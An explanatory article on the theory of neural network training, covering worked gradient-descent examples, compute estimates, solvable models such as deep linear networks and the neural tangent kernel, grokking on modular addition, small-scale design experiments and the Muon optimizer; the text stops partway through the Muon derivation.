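# Mechanistic understanding of neural network training, and forecasting behaviour and cost without it

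## How large networks are trained and what explaining it would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program first sets the parameters to small random values. It then feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. It repeats this process hundreds of thousands of times. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are trained this way and have billions of parameters.

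The whole training procedure can be described on one page, and engineers can record every number in it while it runs. But nobody can work out from that description what the finished network will be able to do or how often it will make mistakes. People who plan or judge a training run still need to forecast its loss, stability, abilities, failures, energy use and cost, and they do this mostly by measuring earlier and smaller runs. The lack of an explanation hurts some of these forecasts much more than others.

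### One step of training, by hand

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce any such system to four ingredients. The architecture is the function itself, written f(x; θ), which turns an input x into an output by a chain of simple operations using the parameters θ. The data are example inputs, usually with the outputs that people want for them. The loss, L(θ), is one number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. The update rule changes the parameters, and in its plainest form it reads:

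θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The minus sign moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the size of the move. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training starts, like the width of the network or the number of examples per update.

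The smallest possible model, f(x) = wx, has one parameter, w. Suppose it is trained on a single example, where the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2, so the error is −4 and the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × x × error = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the update changes w to 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error is −2.4, so one step has reduced the loss by almost two thirds, to 5.76.

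We can calculate the error without running the training steps, because algebra shows that each step multiplies it by 1 − 8η. At this learning rate the factor is 0.6, so after ten steps the error is −4 × 0.6¹⁰, or about −0.024. Training stops converging when η reaches 0.25. At that value the factor is −1, so the error alternates between −4 and 4 forever, and above it the error grows with each step. This one formula is a complete theory of training for this model.

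Chaining just two parameters, as in f(x) = vwx, is enough to remove the constant factor. The gradient for w now contains v, and the gradient for v contains w, so each parameter's correction depends on the other's current value. A large network has billions of parameters that depend on each other in this way, with nonlinear operations between the layers.

### From raw text to a finished model

In a language model, the examples are stretches of text, which software first cuts into tokens that are words or parts of words. The usual architecture is the transformer, whose layers alternate between attention, where each position in the text uses information from earlier positions, and blocks that process each position separately. The output is a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so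 a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a large training run from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained a model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Each update averaged over about 8 million tokens, so there were roughly two thirds of a million updates. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 updates to a peak of 0.0006, then declined. That peak is twice the one the team used for its 7-billion-parameter model. The team calls this choice unintuitive, though the larger model's bigger batch of tokens per update partly offsets the higher rate.

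Such runs use a refined version of the plain update rule. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which takes an earlier and smaller Olmo model through the later stages of training, lists the settings for AdamW, a common choice. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, uses these averages to set the size of each parameter's step, and can shrink the parameters slightly at every update.

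After pretraining, the Olmo 3 team trained the model on 100 billion more tokens, richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. They kept the same training loop throughout but changed the data and the learning rate. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

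Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller set of chosen conversations. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the loss at this stage covers only the assistant's side of the conversation, so the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate the questions. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

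Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the loop more deeply, because the model no longer has a given text to imitate. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources that went into Olmo 3, describes two workloads. In the generator, the model writes attempts at a problem, and the trainer updates the parameters on those attempts. A checker scores each attempt, for example by comparing its final answer with the known one. In a common version, the trainer compares each score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempt then counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (before rescaling), and the update makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four are correct, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem,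 so the Olmo 3 team filtered out problems that the model already solved too often. A small penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

RL complicates prediction of the outcome because the model generates its own training data. A change to the parameters therefore also changes the data used for later updates, whereas in pretraining the data stay fixed.

The order of stages is fairly standard. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, follow almost the same order for a model they trained on AMD chips. The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 of 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stages, and 45 billion in everything after. Pretraining is about 97% of the total.

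### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. A good estimate needs only two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains how to estimate the computation used in training. In the forward pass, from input to output, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many. This is because, as *TESSERA v2* (2026) explains, each layer needs two operations per parameter to find how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer below, and another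 two to find how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters. The total is about six operations per parameter per token. Multiplying this by the large Olmo 3 model's 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens gives about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The estimate leaves out some arithmetic, including attention's comparisons between tokens, which involve no parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignores these comparisons because they are typically under 10% of the total. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% above the simple formula for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 20% above it for the 70-billion-parameter one, with both reading 4,096 tokens at a time. The gap grows as inputs get longer.

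Counting the wrong parameters causes a larger error. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not much more than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. RL also requires a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate an attempt, another to check it against the reference copy, and the usual six operations per parameter for the update, for a total of ten operations per parameter for each generated token.

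This forecast requires no theory of learning because it follows from the architecture alone. It would be the same even if the network learned nothing, so it does not indicate what the network will learn from the compute.

### Why the equations do not give the answer

Someone training a neural network can inspect every parameter, gradient, loss value and training example. Few sciences have such access to their subject. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that the obstacle to understanding these networks, which are often called black boxes, is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Enormous numbers of parameters interact nonlinearly, their paths depend in subtle ways on the hyperparameters, and no one has yet found a simple mathematical description of natural data.

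The equations give the answer in the sense that a computer can follow them step by step to the end, but doing that is the training run itself. We lack a shortcut, like the factor 1 − 8η, that gives the state after a million steps without taking them. Simon and colleagues believe that such regularities exist and will add up to a theory. Others doubt it, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on who is right.

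Olmo 3 is a fair test of the diagnosis because its developers had access to everything that went into the model. They still could not calculate a good learning rate for fine-tuning the large model, so they tried four candidates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and compared the results. They attribute this to theory being "less developed" for the stages after pretraining, particularly RL.

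As Liu and colleagues complain, the developers of the leading proprietary models do not disclose their training data or methods. Outsiders forecasting the behaviour of such a model may go wrong simply because they lack this information, and even a perfect theory of training would not help them much without it.

### What Kepler had and Newton added

Around 1600, Johannes Kepler had Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions in the sky. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), his decisive step was to stop adding circles to circles and look for a single simple curve that would generate the observations. He found the ellipse. He later found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, so a planet four times as far out as the Earth takes eight years to go round. The rule is accurate, but Kepler could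 not derive it from anything deeper. Newton later derived it from his laws of motion and a gravitational pull that weakens with the square of the distance.

In an article by the news agency Europa Press, Alexander Atanasov, a Harvard physicist and one of Simon's co-authors, compares the study of neural networks to the study of planetary motion before Newton. On this view, the field has laws that describe regularities, as Kepler's did, but still lacks a theory that explains them, as gravity explained Kepler's. The comparison is inexact because Newton had to discover the equation of motion, which neural network researchers do not have to do.

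 In training, engineers wrote that equation themselves, and the missing part is the derivation that leads from it to the regularities they measure.

An empirical law is a formula that fits existing measurements and predicts new ones, but does not explain why they follow that pattern. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a language model's parameters reduces its loss by about 5% when data and training time are ample. Theorists have proposed several explanations, but they cannot yet reliably calculate this figure in advance for realistic networks.

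A mechanism of learning is the process by which data, architecture and update rule produce the trained network. Simon and colleagues cite a 2014 example in which Andrew Saxe and colleagues studied networks without nonlinear operations. Under simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting values, they derived from the update rule that these networks learn stronger links between inputs and outputs before weaker ones.

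A learned mechanism is a computation that researchers find inside the trained network. A well-known example is the induction head, a component of the network's attention layers. When a token recurs in a text, the induction head attends to its earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If an unusual first name and surname appear together on page one, the model can predict the surname when the first name appears again on page three. Finding an induction head explains how the model makes this prediction, but not why training produced the head.

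*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an accurate mathematical relationship need not explain anything, and lists what would count in its favour, including novel predictions and sound reasoning about what would happen if things were different. For a forecaster, an explanation should predict cases that nobody used in building it, show where it stops holding, and show what to change to get a different result. Newton's account does all three. It covers the moons of Jupiter as well as the planets, shows that Kepler's rule must be slightly off for a planet heavy enough to pull noticeably on the Sun, and gives the new period if the Sun's mass were to double. The one-line theory of the one-parameter model does equally well within its tiny domain. It predicts the error at any step, shows that training fails to converge at learning rates of 0.25 or above, and identifies the learning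 rate as the setting to lower.

The 0.95 rule meets the first demand over a wide range of sizes. It is weak on the second because its formula contains no size at which the trend flattens, although Kaplan and colleagues note that this must happen before the loss reaches zero. On the third, it supports using a bigger model but gives no guidance about better data. An induction head does better on the third, since an experimenter can disable it and see the model copy less well, but finding one in this year's model does not guarantee that next year's will have one.

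Sometimes a learned mechanism can explain an empirical law. In a small regression problem described by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, researchers found that the loss fell in inverse proportion to the network's size. They then looked inside the networks and found that wider ones contained more small subnetworks that each did the task, and that the output averaged over them. The variance of an average of independent estimates falls in inverse proportion to their number, which accounts for the law. This explanation also suggests that the law should start to break down when the subnetworks make the same mistakes, because adding more of them would no longer cancel the errors.

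## Training explained in cases simple enough to solve

The one-parameter model has a complete theory because every training step multiplies its error by the same number. Theorists have looked for richer systems that they can still solve. Each of these leaves out something that real language models have, and its value for forecasting depends on whether its results still hold when that part is added back.

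### Networks without nonlinear operations

A deep linear network is a chain of layers that only multiply and add. With two layers it computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. A single layer could represent the same function, but the chain trains differently because its weights multiply each other, as in the model f(x) = vwx.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* under four assumptions. The training steps are small enough that the weights follow a smooth path. The input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The starting weights are small and of equal size in both layers. They also line up with the patterns in the data, so the patterns do not interfere with each other.

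The task then splits into independent modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the data link the two. In a table of animals and their features, a strong mode might separate birds from fish and a weaker one canaries from robins. For each mode the first layer has one effective weight, a, and the second has another, b, so the network's version of the link has size u = ab. When a and b are equal, their update equations combine into one:

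τ × du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here τ, the time constant, is 1 divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is close to zero, because u itself is a factor on the right, and slow again as u approaches s. In between it is fast. The time that u takes to grow from a starting size u₀ is

t = (τ/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong mode is half learned (u = 2) after (1/8) × ln 3999, or about 1.04, time constants, and the weak mode after (1/2) × ln 999, or about 3.45. By the time the network has learned 90% of the strong mode, it has learned only 1.4% of the weak one. At a learning rate of 0.001, a time constant is 1,000 passes through the data, so the halfway points come after roughly 1,040 and 3,450 passes.

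Saxe and colleagues checked how much the special starting weights matter by simulating linear networks that started from small random weights. The theory's curves still fitted reasonably well. They also fitted a nonlinear network trained on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. The theory also predicts that, with well-chosen starting weights, the number of training steps should level off as layers are added, provided that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to depth. When they trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, they found both the levelling off and the fall in learning rate.

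None of the four assumptions holds for a large language model, and its layers are not linear. The formula therefore cannot predict the step at which such a model will learn algebra, and nobody knows how to calculate s for algebra in a collection of web pages. A weaker form of the ordering appears in several studies cited by Simon and colleagues, in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. The formula also shows that a long plateau can be followed by a steep rise without any sudden cause, because the same equation governs both.

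### Straightening the network out

A different simplification keeps the network nonlinear in its input but makes it linear in its parameters. It replaces the network with its tangent at the starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is that of the output, not of the loss. A training step on an example x′ moves the parameters along ∇f(x′; θ₀), and this move changes the output for some other input x in proportion to

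K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This quantity, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. For the one-parameter model f(x) = wx, the kernel K is x times x′. On the single training example, K is 2 × 2 = 4, so the earlier factor 1 − 8η equals 1 − 2ηK.

With many examples, K becomes a table with one entry for each pair of examples. The errors then separate into independent combinations, each of which shrinks by its own constant factor per step. After training, the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training inputs, plus whatever the network produced at the start. Statisticians have long studied this method, which they call kernel regression. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the problem is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

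In a real network the gradients change as the parameters move, so the kernel changes too. But Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that as the layers of a plain feedforward network grow infinitely wide, the kernel converges to one that stays fixed throughout a training run of bounded length and depends only on the number of layers (as described in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2019).

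The fixed kernel follows from the architecture, so theorists can use it to predict which functions an architecture learns easily. If they also know the statistics of the data, they can calculate the average error on new examples before any training.

### Shortage of data as a hidden penalty

Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed set of features, often with more features than examples. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) worked out when such a model does well on new data. Older statistical advice was that it would memorise its training data and do badly on anything new.

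They study ridge regression, which fits N weights to P examples by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights small. Their central result is that the fitted model behaves, on average, as if the penalty were a larger number κ:

κ = λ / (1 − (N/P) × df₁(κ))

The term df₁(κ) is the average, over all directions in the data, of the ratio variance / (variance + κ). The model learns directions with variance far above κ, where the ratio is close to 1, and ignores those with variance far below κ, where it is close to 0. Because κ appears on both sides of the equation, finding its value requires solving the equation.

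In a finite sample of high-dimensional data, some directions look more variable than they are, and others do not show up at all. These random errors are too many to track individually, but when N and P are both large, their average effect is to replace the ridge penalty λ with κ. The average fitted model is exactly what ridge regression with penalty κ would give on unlimited data. Physicists call this kind of replacement renormalisation.

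Suppose every direction has variance 1, the penalty λ is zero, and there are 200 weights and 100 examples. Then κ = N/P − 1 = 1, and the average fit recovers 1/(1 + κ), or half, of each true weight. The shortage of data shrinks the average fit as a penalty would, because 100 examples determine the weights in only 100 of the 200 dimensions and the smallest solution is zero in the rest.

κ does not account for the variation from one sample to the next, which produces an effect called double descent. For example, a model might have 100 weights and no penalty, with noise of variance 0.1 in the answers and true weights whose squares add up to 1. The formula for the test error then gives 0.6 with 50 examples but 1.0 with 90, so the extra data make the model as bad as always predicting zero. The error is infinite at 100 examples, falls back to 1.0 at 110 and reaches 0.1 at 200. Near the peak, the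 model has just enough freedom to fit all the noise, and κ is too close to zero to limit this. With far more weights than examples, κ is large enough to limit it again.

The theory can also forecast the error on new examples without any test data. This test error is about the training error times the square of κ/λ, a ratio that can be estimated from the training inputs alone. If the ratio is 1.5, the test error should be about 2.25 times the training error. Atanasov and colleagues report that this estimate accurately predicted how the error of kernel regression falls with more data, even when the kernel came from a pretrained neural network.

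The assumption of Gaussian data is less of a problem for language models than it seems, because many kinds of high-dimensional data give the same errors as Gaussian data with matching averages and correlations. The assumption of fixed features is a bigger problem. The ratio of data to parameters also differs. The large Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 170 tokens per parameter, so having more parameters than examples is more typical of fine-tuning on a small dataset. The general lesson that a huge model need not overfit still applies. Pehlevan suggested to Europa Press that the same mechanism might explain why today's networks avoid overfitting, but this is still a conjecture for networks that learn their own features.

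### When the weights move and when they don't

The tangent is a good approximation only if the parameters stay near their starting point. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that whether they do depends less on the size of the network than on the scale of its output.

Their experiment uses two small networks. A teacher with three hidden neurons produces the correct answers, and a student with more neurons learns from them. They varied the size of the student's starting weights, pairing its neurons so that their outputs cancelled and the student's initial output was zero at every scale. In this kind of network, making the starting weights ten times larger is equivalent to multiplying the output by a hundred.

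Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 student neurons and an explicit multiplier on the output. At a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and turned until they clustered around the teacher's three directions. At a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Chizat and colleagues named training in which the weights hardly move "lazy", and the other kind is now usually called "rich".

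A model with one parameter shows why. Let the model be f(x) = α(w² − 1)x, with w starting at 1 so that the output starts at zero, and let the correct answer for x = 1 be 1. At α = 30, the model outputs the correct answer when w reaches 1.0165, and the tangent at the start gives 1.0167. At α = 0.1, w has to reach 3.32, but the tangent gives 6. The kernel grows by 3% in the first case and elevenfold in the second. With a large multiplier, small changes in the weights change the output a lot, so training finishes before the curvature matters.

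Lazy students also learned less. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, the test loss rose with the scale and levelled off at exactly the loss of the linearised model. Chizat and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Two widened image networks reached 89.7% and 91.0% accuracy with normal training but only 61.7% and 56.7% when linearised. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of learning features, because the linearised networks had not fitted their training images, which Chizat and colleagues put down to a badly conditioned problem. A linearised network that another group designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4%, still well below normal training, though it was trained without the altered copies of images that usually raise accuracy.

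These results also explain how infinitely wide networks behave. With the usual starting weights, which are proportional to one over the square root of the width, a network becomes lazy as it gets wider. If the final layer's starting weights are instead proportional to one over the width, the weights have to move further to compensate, and even an infinitely wide network learns features. This second scaling became part of μP, a set of rules for reusing small models' settings on larger ones.

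Pretraining is not lazy in any useful sense. It has to build structures such as induction heads, and a theory whose features never change cannot describe how it does so. Linearised models also tend to overstate how much data a network needs. Fine-tuning may be different. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation during fine-tuning, when the pretrained network already has most of the features it needs. If this holds up, kernel theory could be more useful for shorter stages such as fine-tuning than for pretraining, which costs the most.

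### Solvable models that learn features

A newer group of models keeps the nonlinearity in both the input and the parameters, but makes strong assumptions about the data. In one common set-up, the inputs are random Gaussian vectors with many components, but the answer depends on only a few hidden directions. Theorists have proved that networks which learn features need fewer examples here than kernel methods do, because they can find the relevant directions and concentrate on them. These proofs quantify an advantage of the rich regime that the student-teacher models only suggest.

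Two-layer networks whose nonlinear operation is squaring have been especially productive to study. The output is a sum of terms a(w · x)², which can be rewritten using a single matrix that combines all the weights. Theorists need to follow only that matrix, however many neurons the network has. Simon and colleagues list several papers from 2025 that derive the exact errors, training paths and scaling laws of such networks. In the same line of work, *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) studies two-layer networks that learn from a noisy teacher of the same design, with a penalty on the squared weights. These networks learn both layers, whereas most earlier theory of this kind held the first layer at random values.

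Other recent models deal with attention or with the memorisation of facts, but Simon and colleagues concede that "no unified framework has emerged". The qualitative point about features seems to hold for real language models. The exact formulas do not transfer, because real text is not Gaussian, a language model has dozens of layers, and nobody can write down the teacher that generated the text on the internet.

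### Sudden generalisation on modular addition

The best-studied nonlinear case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 gives 37. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on small tasks of this sort could fit all their training examples early and then, long afterwards, suddenly begin to get new ones right, which they called grokking.

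Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered one such network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, showing it the whole training set at every step. It soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

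The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and adding b turns the point further round. For each candidate answer c, the network then computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113, which is largest when c is correct. With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 against 5, because only the right answer gives a high cosine for every k. The method is called the Fourier algorithm because Fourier analysis deals with sums of waves like these.

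Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the output. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they kept only those five. The rest of the output was therefore slightly harming performance.

Nanda and colleagues could then look back through the training run for early signs of the algorithm. For roughly the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised its examples. From then until about step 9,400, it gradually built up the Fourier algorithm, while its scores on both old and new examples stayed flat. Accuracy on new examples jumped only in the last phase, up to about step 14,000, when the network shed the memorised answers. Even so, the researchers said they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

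Theory has since explained a good part of the timing. The main ingredient is weight decay, the small shrinkage of all parameters at every update. Memorising takes large weights and the Fourier algorithm needs smaller ones. Once the network fits its training examples, the gradient nearly vanishes along directions that leave its answers unchanged, and weight decay is the only force left there. It removes a fixed fraction per step, so the time needed to shrink from one size to another is roughly

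delay ≈ ln(V_start / V_end) / (2 × learning rate × weight decay)

where V is the sum of the squared weights. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this late phase exactly for linear models whose updates carry momentum, and found that the measured delays on modular addition followed the predicted scaling.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested the idea on many runs. Across its experiments, the number of steps before generalisation, multiplied by the learning rate and the weight decay, averaged 9.58. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, for which this average gives about 9,600 steps. That is close to the roughly 10,000 they observed, although the experiments differ in other ways and the match may be partly luck. The theory also correctly predicted no delay on a task called sparse parity, where memorising does not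 make the weights larger.

In a stricter test, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fitted two constants on a single combination of settings and used them to predict the delay in 26 other runs, where it varied by up to a factor of 41. The average error was 17.7%, about as large as the variation between repeated runs with the same settings, so the remaining error on this task is mostly chance. But the two constants still have to come from a measured run, so the prediction is not yet derived from the update rule alone.

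Researchers still disagree about what weight decay does. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, none of the six runs generalised when the experimenters either froze the size of the weights or switched off their decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) interprets such failures as delays that outlast the experiment. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which delayed generalisation occurs without weight decay. The last two results suggest that weight decay determines how long the delay lasts in the usual experiments, but that other slow processes can also cause a delay.

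The task also doesn't determine the algorithm's details, and changing the hyperparameters can change the circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains which frequencies a two-layer network ends up using as the result of a kind of lottery among those present in its random starting weights. According to earlier work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here, while transformers use far fewer.

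Several assumptions behind the timing law fail for large language models. Pretraining mostly uses fresh text, whereas the small transformer saw the same few thousand pairs at every step. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappeared when they supplied enough data. Large transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales their internal signals and weakens the link between the size of the weights and what the network computes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* finds that layer normalisation alters the effect, and that even without it the law's exponent is roughly twice as large in a network with attention as in a simple one.

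The broader lesson, that a flat test score can hide steady progress, is more robust because it applies to any network. Using it for a forecast is harder. Nanda and colleagues could measure the hidden progress only because they already knew the five frequencies, which they had found in the finished network.

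## Designing a model by trial and error or from theory

The solved cases are little help to an engineer choosing an update rule or deciding where a transformer should rescale its signals. Engineers make most of these choices by experimenting on small models. In a few cases, researchers have instead started from a principle and derived the design it requires, but they have also needed many experiments.

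### Testing changes on small models

The usual procedure starts from a baseline, which is a model and training recipe that already work. Engineers train small models with and without one change, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much the result varies by chance. Engineers then test changes that lower the loss on progressively larger models. They add the changes that help at every size to the baseline and repeat the procedure.

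Small models are attractive because training cost rises steeply with size. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, doubling the parameters quadruples the cost. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that one run at a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

They used such models to revisit a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. A transformer adds each block's output to the block's input, which gives the signal a direct route past the block. The original transformer of 2017 had its normalisation layers after this addition (post-norm) and was delicate to train. In 2018 researchers moved them to the start of each block, off the direct route (pre-norm). A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of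 data. The question was not settled until 2020, when a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm improves the gradients at the start of training.

To see whether experiments using little compute could have answered the question, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with randomly chosen hyperparameters. All 1,535 runs together used about as much compute as four or five runs at a billion parameters. The 256 largest runs account for 86% of that compute, while the 639 smallest together used about 1% of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

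Pre-norm scaled better across the sizes the researchers tested, and good settings for it were easier to find. This agrees with current practice, but the researchers knew the accepted answer before they began, so a question that is still open would be a harder test of the method.

### How small experiments mislead

Poor tuning is the biggest danger. Only 7.9% of the settings that Lourie and colleagues sampled at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and 73% for the larger model.

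This can completely hide a regular pattern. When the researchers tried 4 settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Others had concluded that scaling laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or less are unreliable. Lourie and colleagues blame the tuning for this. They found that how they counted a model's parameters made little difference, although people argue about that choice more.

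Larger models are easier to tune because fewer independent combinations of settings affect their loss near the optimum. If γ is the number of such combinations, the error that remains after M random trials shrinks roughly as

error ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Running sixteen times as many trials cuts the error to a quarter when γ = 4 and to 1/256 when γ = 1. Lourie and colleagues estimate that γ falls towards 1 as models grow. They also tried to find a formula for how the loss depends on the settings across model sizes, but none of their attempts worked consistently. μP, the most cited practical success of theory, fills part of this gap by specifying how some settings should change with width.

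Even when both designs are tuned, chance can make the worse one look better. Suppose loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new design lowers the mean loss by 0.01. If a team trains each design once, the better design will look worse about 24% of the time. If the team averages four seeds per design, this happens about 8% of the time.

Testing many ideas makes the problem worse. If a team tries 100 changes that do nothing, one run each, the luckiest will on average appear to lower the loss by about 0.025, which is more than the real improvement in the last example. Retraining with new seeds would show that the change does nothing, because the new results don't depend on the first run's luck.

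The ranking of designs can also change with model size. Suppose the loss of design A is 2.0 + 1/√s and the loss of design B is 1.9 + 1.2/√s, where s is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. At s = 1, A has the lower loss, 3.0 compared with 3.1. The losses are equal at s = 4, and at s = 100 B has the lower loss, 2.02 compared with 2.10. B is better at large sizes because its loss approaches 1.9 while A's approaches 2.0, but these limits are hard to estimate from small models, whose losses are still far above them.

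Lourie and colleagues ran into this difficulty in the pre-norm study. When they let each design have its own floor, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those they had trained, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a shared floor. Separately, they fitted the same kind of curve to independent samples of runs, and the estimated floors varied greatly. They therefore put more weight on the comparison near the sizes they had measured, which is sensible but leaves open what happens at a thousand times the size.

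AI systems now do some of the experimenters' work. Lourie and colleagues disclose that AI coding assistants helped implement and run some of their experiments, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested an idea for their attempt to model the hyperparameters. People still chose the question and designed the study. An agent that proposed and tested its own changes around the clock could try far more of them, but many more would also seem to work by luck. It would still need to repeat the tests with fresh seeds and on larger models to tell which improvements were real, and the larger models would still be expensive.

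### Muon and the size of a step

Muon, an optimizer (or update rule) that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a good example of a design that follows from a stated principle.

A layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. If an update changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW x. The later layers have adapted to the current outputs, so a very large change for any input could disrupt them. The principle is therefore to limit the stretch of ΔW, which is the largest factor by which it can multiply the length of an input:

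stretch(ΔW) ≤ η

Within that limit, the best update is the one that lowers the loss most. For a small step, the change in the loss is the sum of every entry in the gradient table G multiplied by the matching entry in ΔW. Linear algebra can split G into separate directions:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input, each u is a direction in its output, and s is the strength with which the gradient connects the two. All the u and v have length 1. The change in the loss becomes

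s₁(u₁ᵀ ΔW v₁) + s₂(u₂ᵀ ΔW v₂) + …

No bracket can be lower than −η, because ΔW cannot stretch any v by more than η. The loss falls fastest when every bracket equals −η, and the update that achieves this is

ΔW = −η(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

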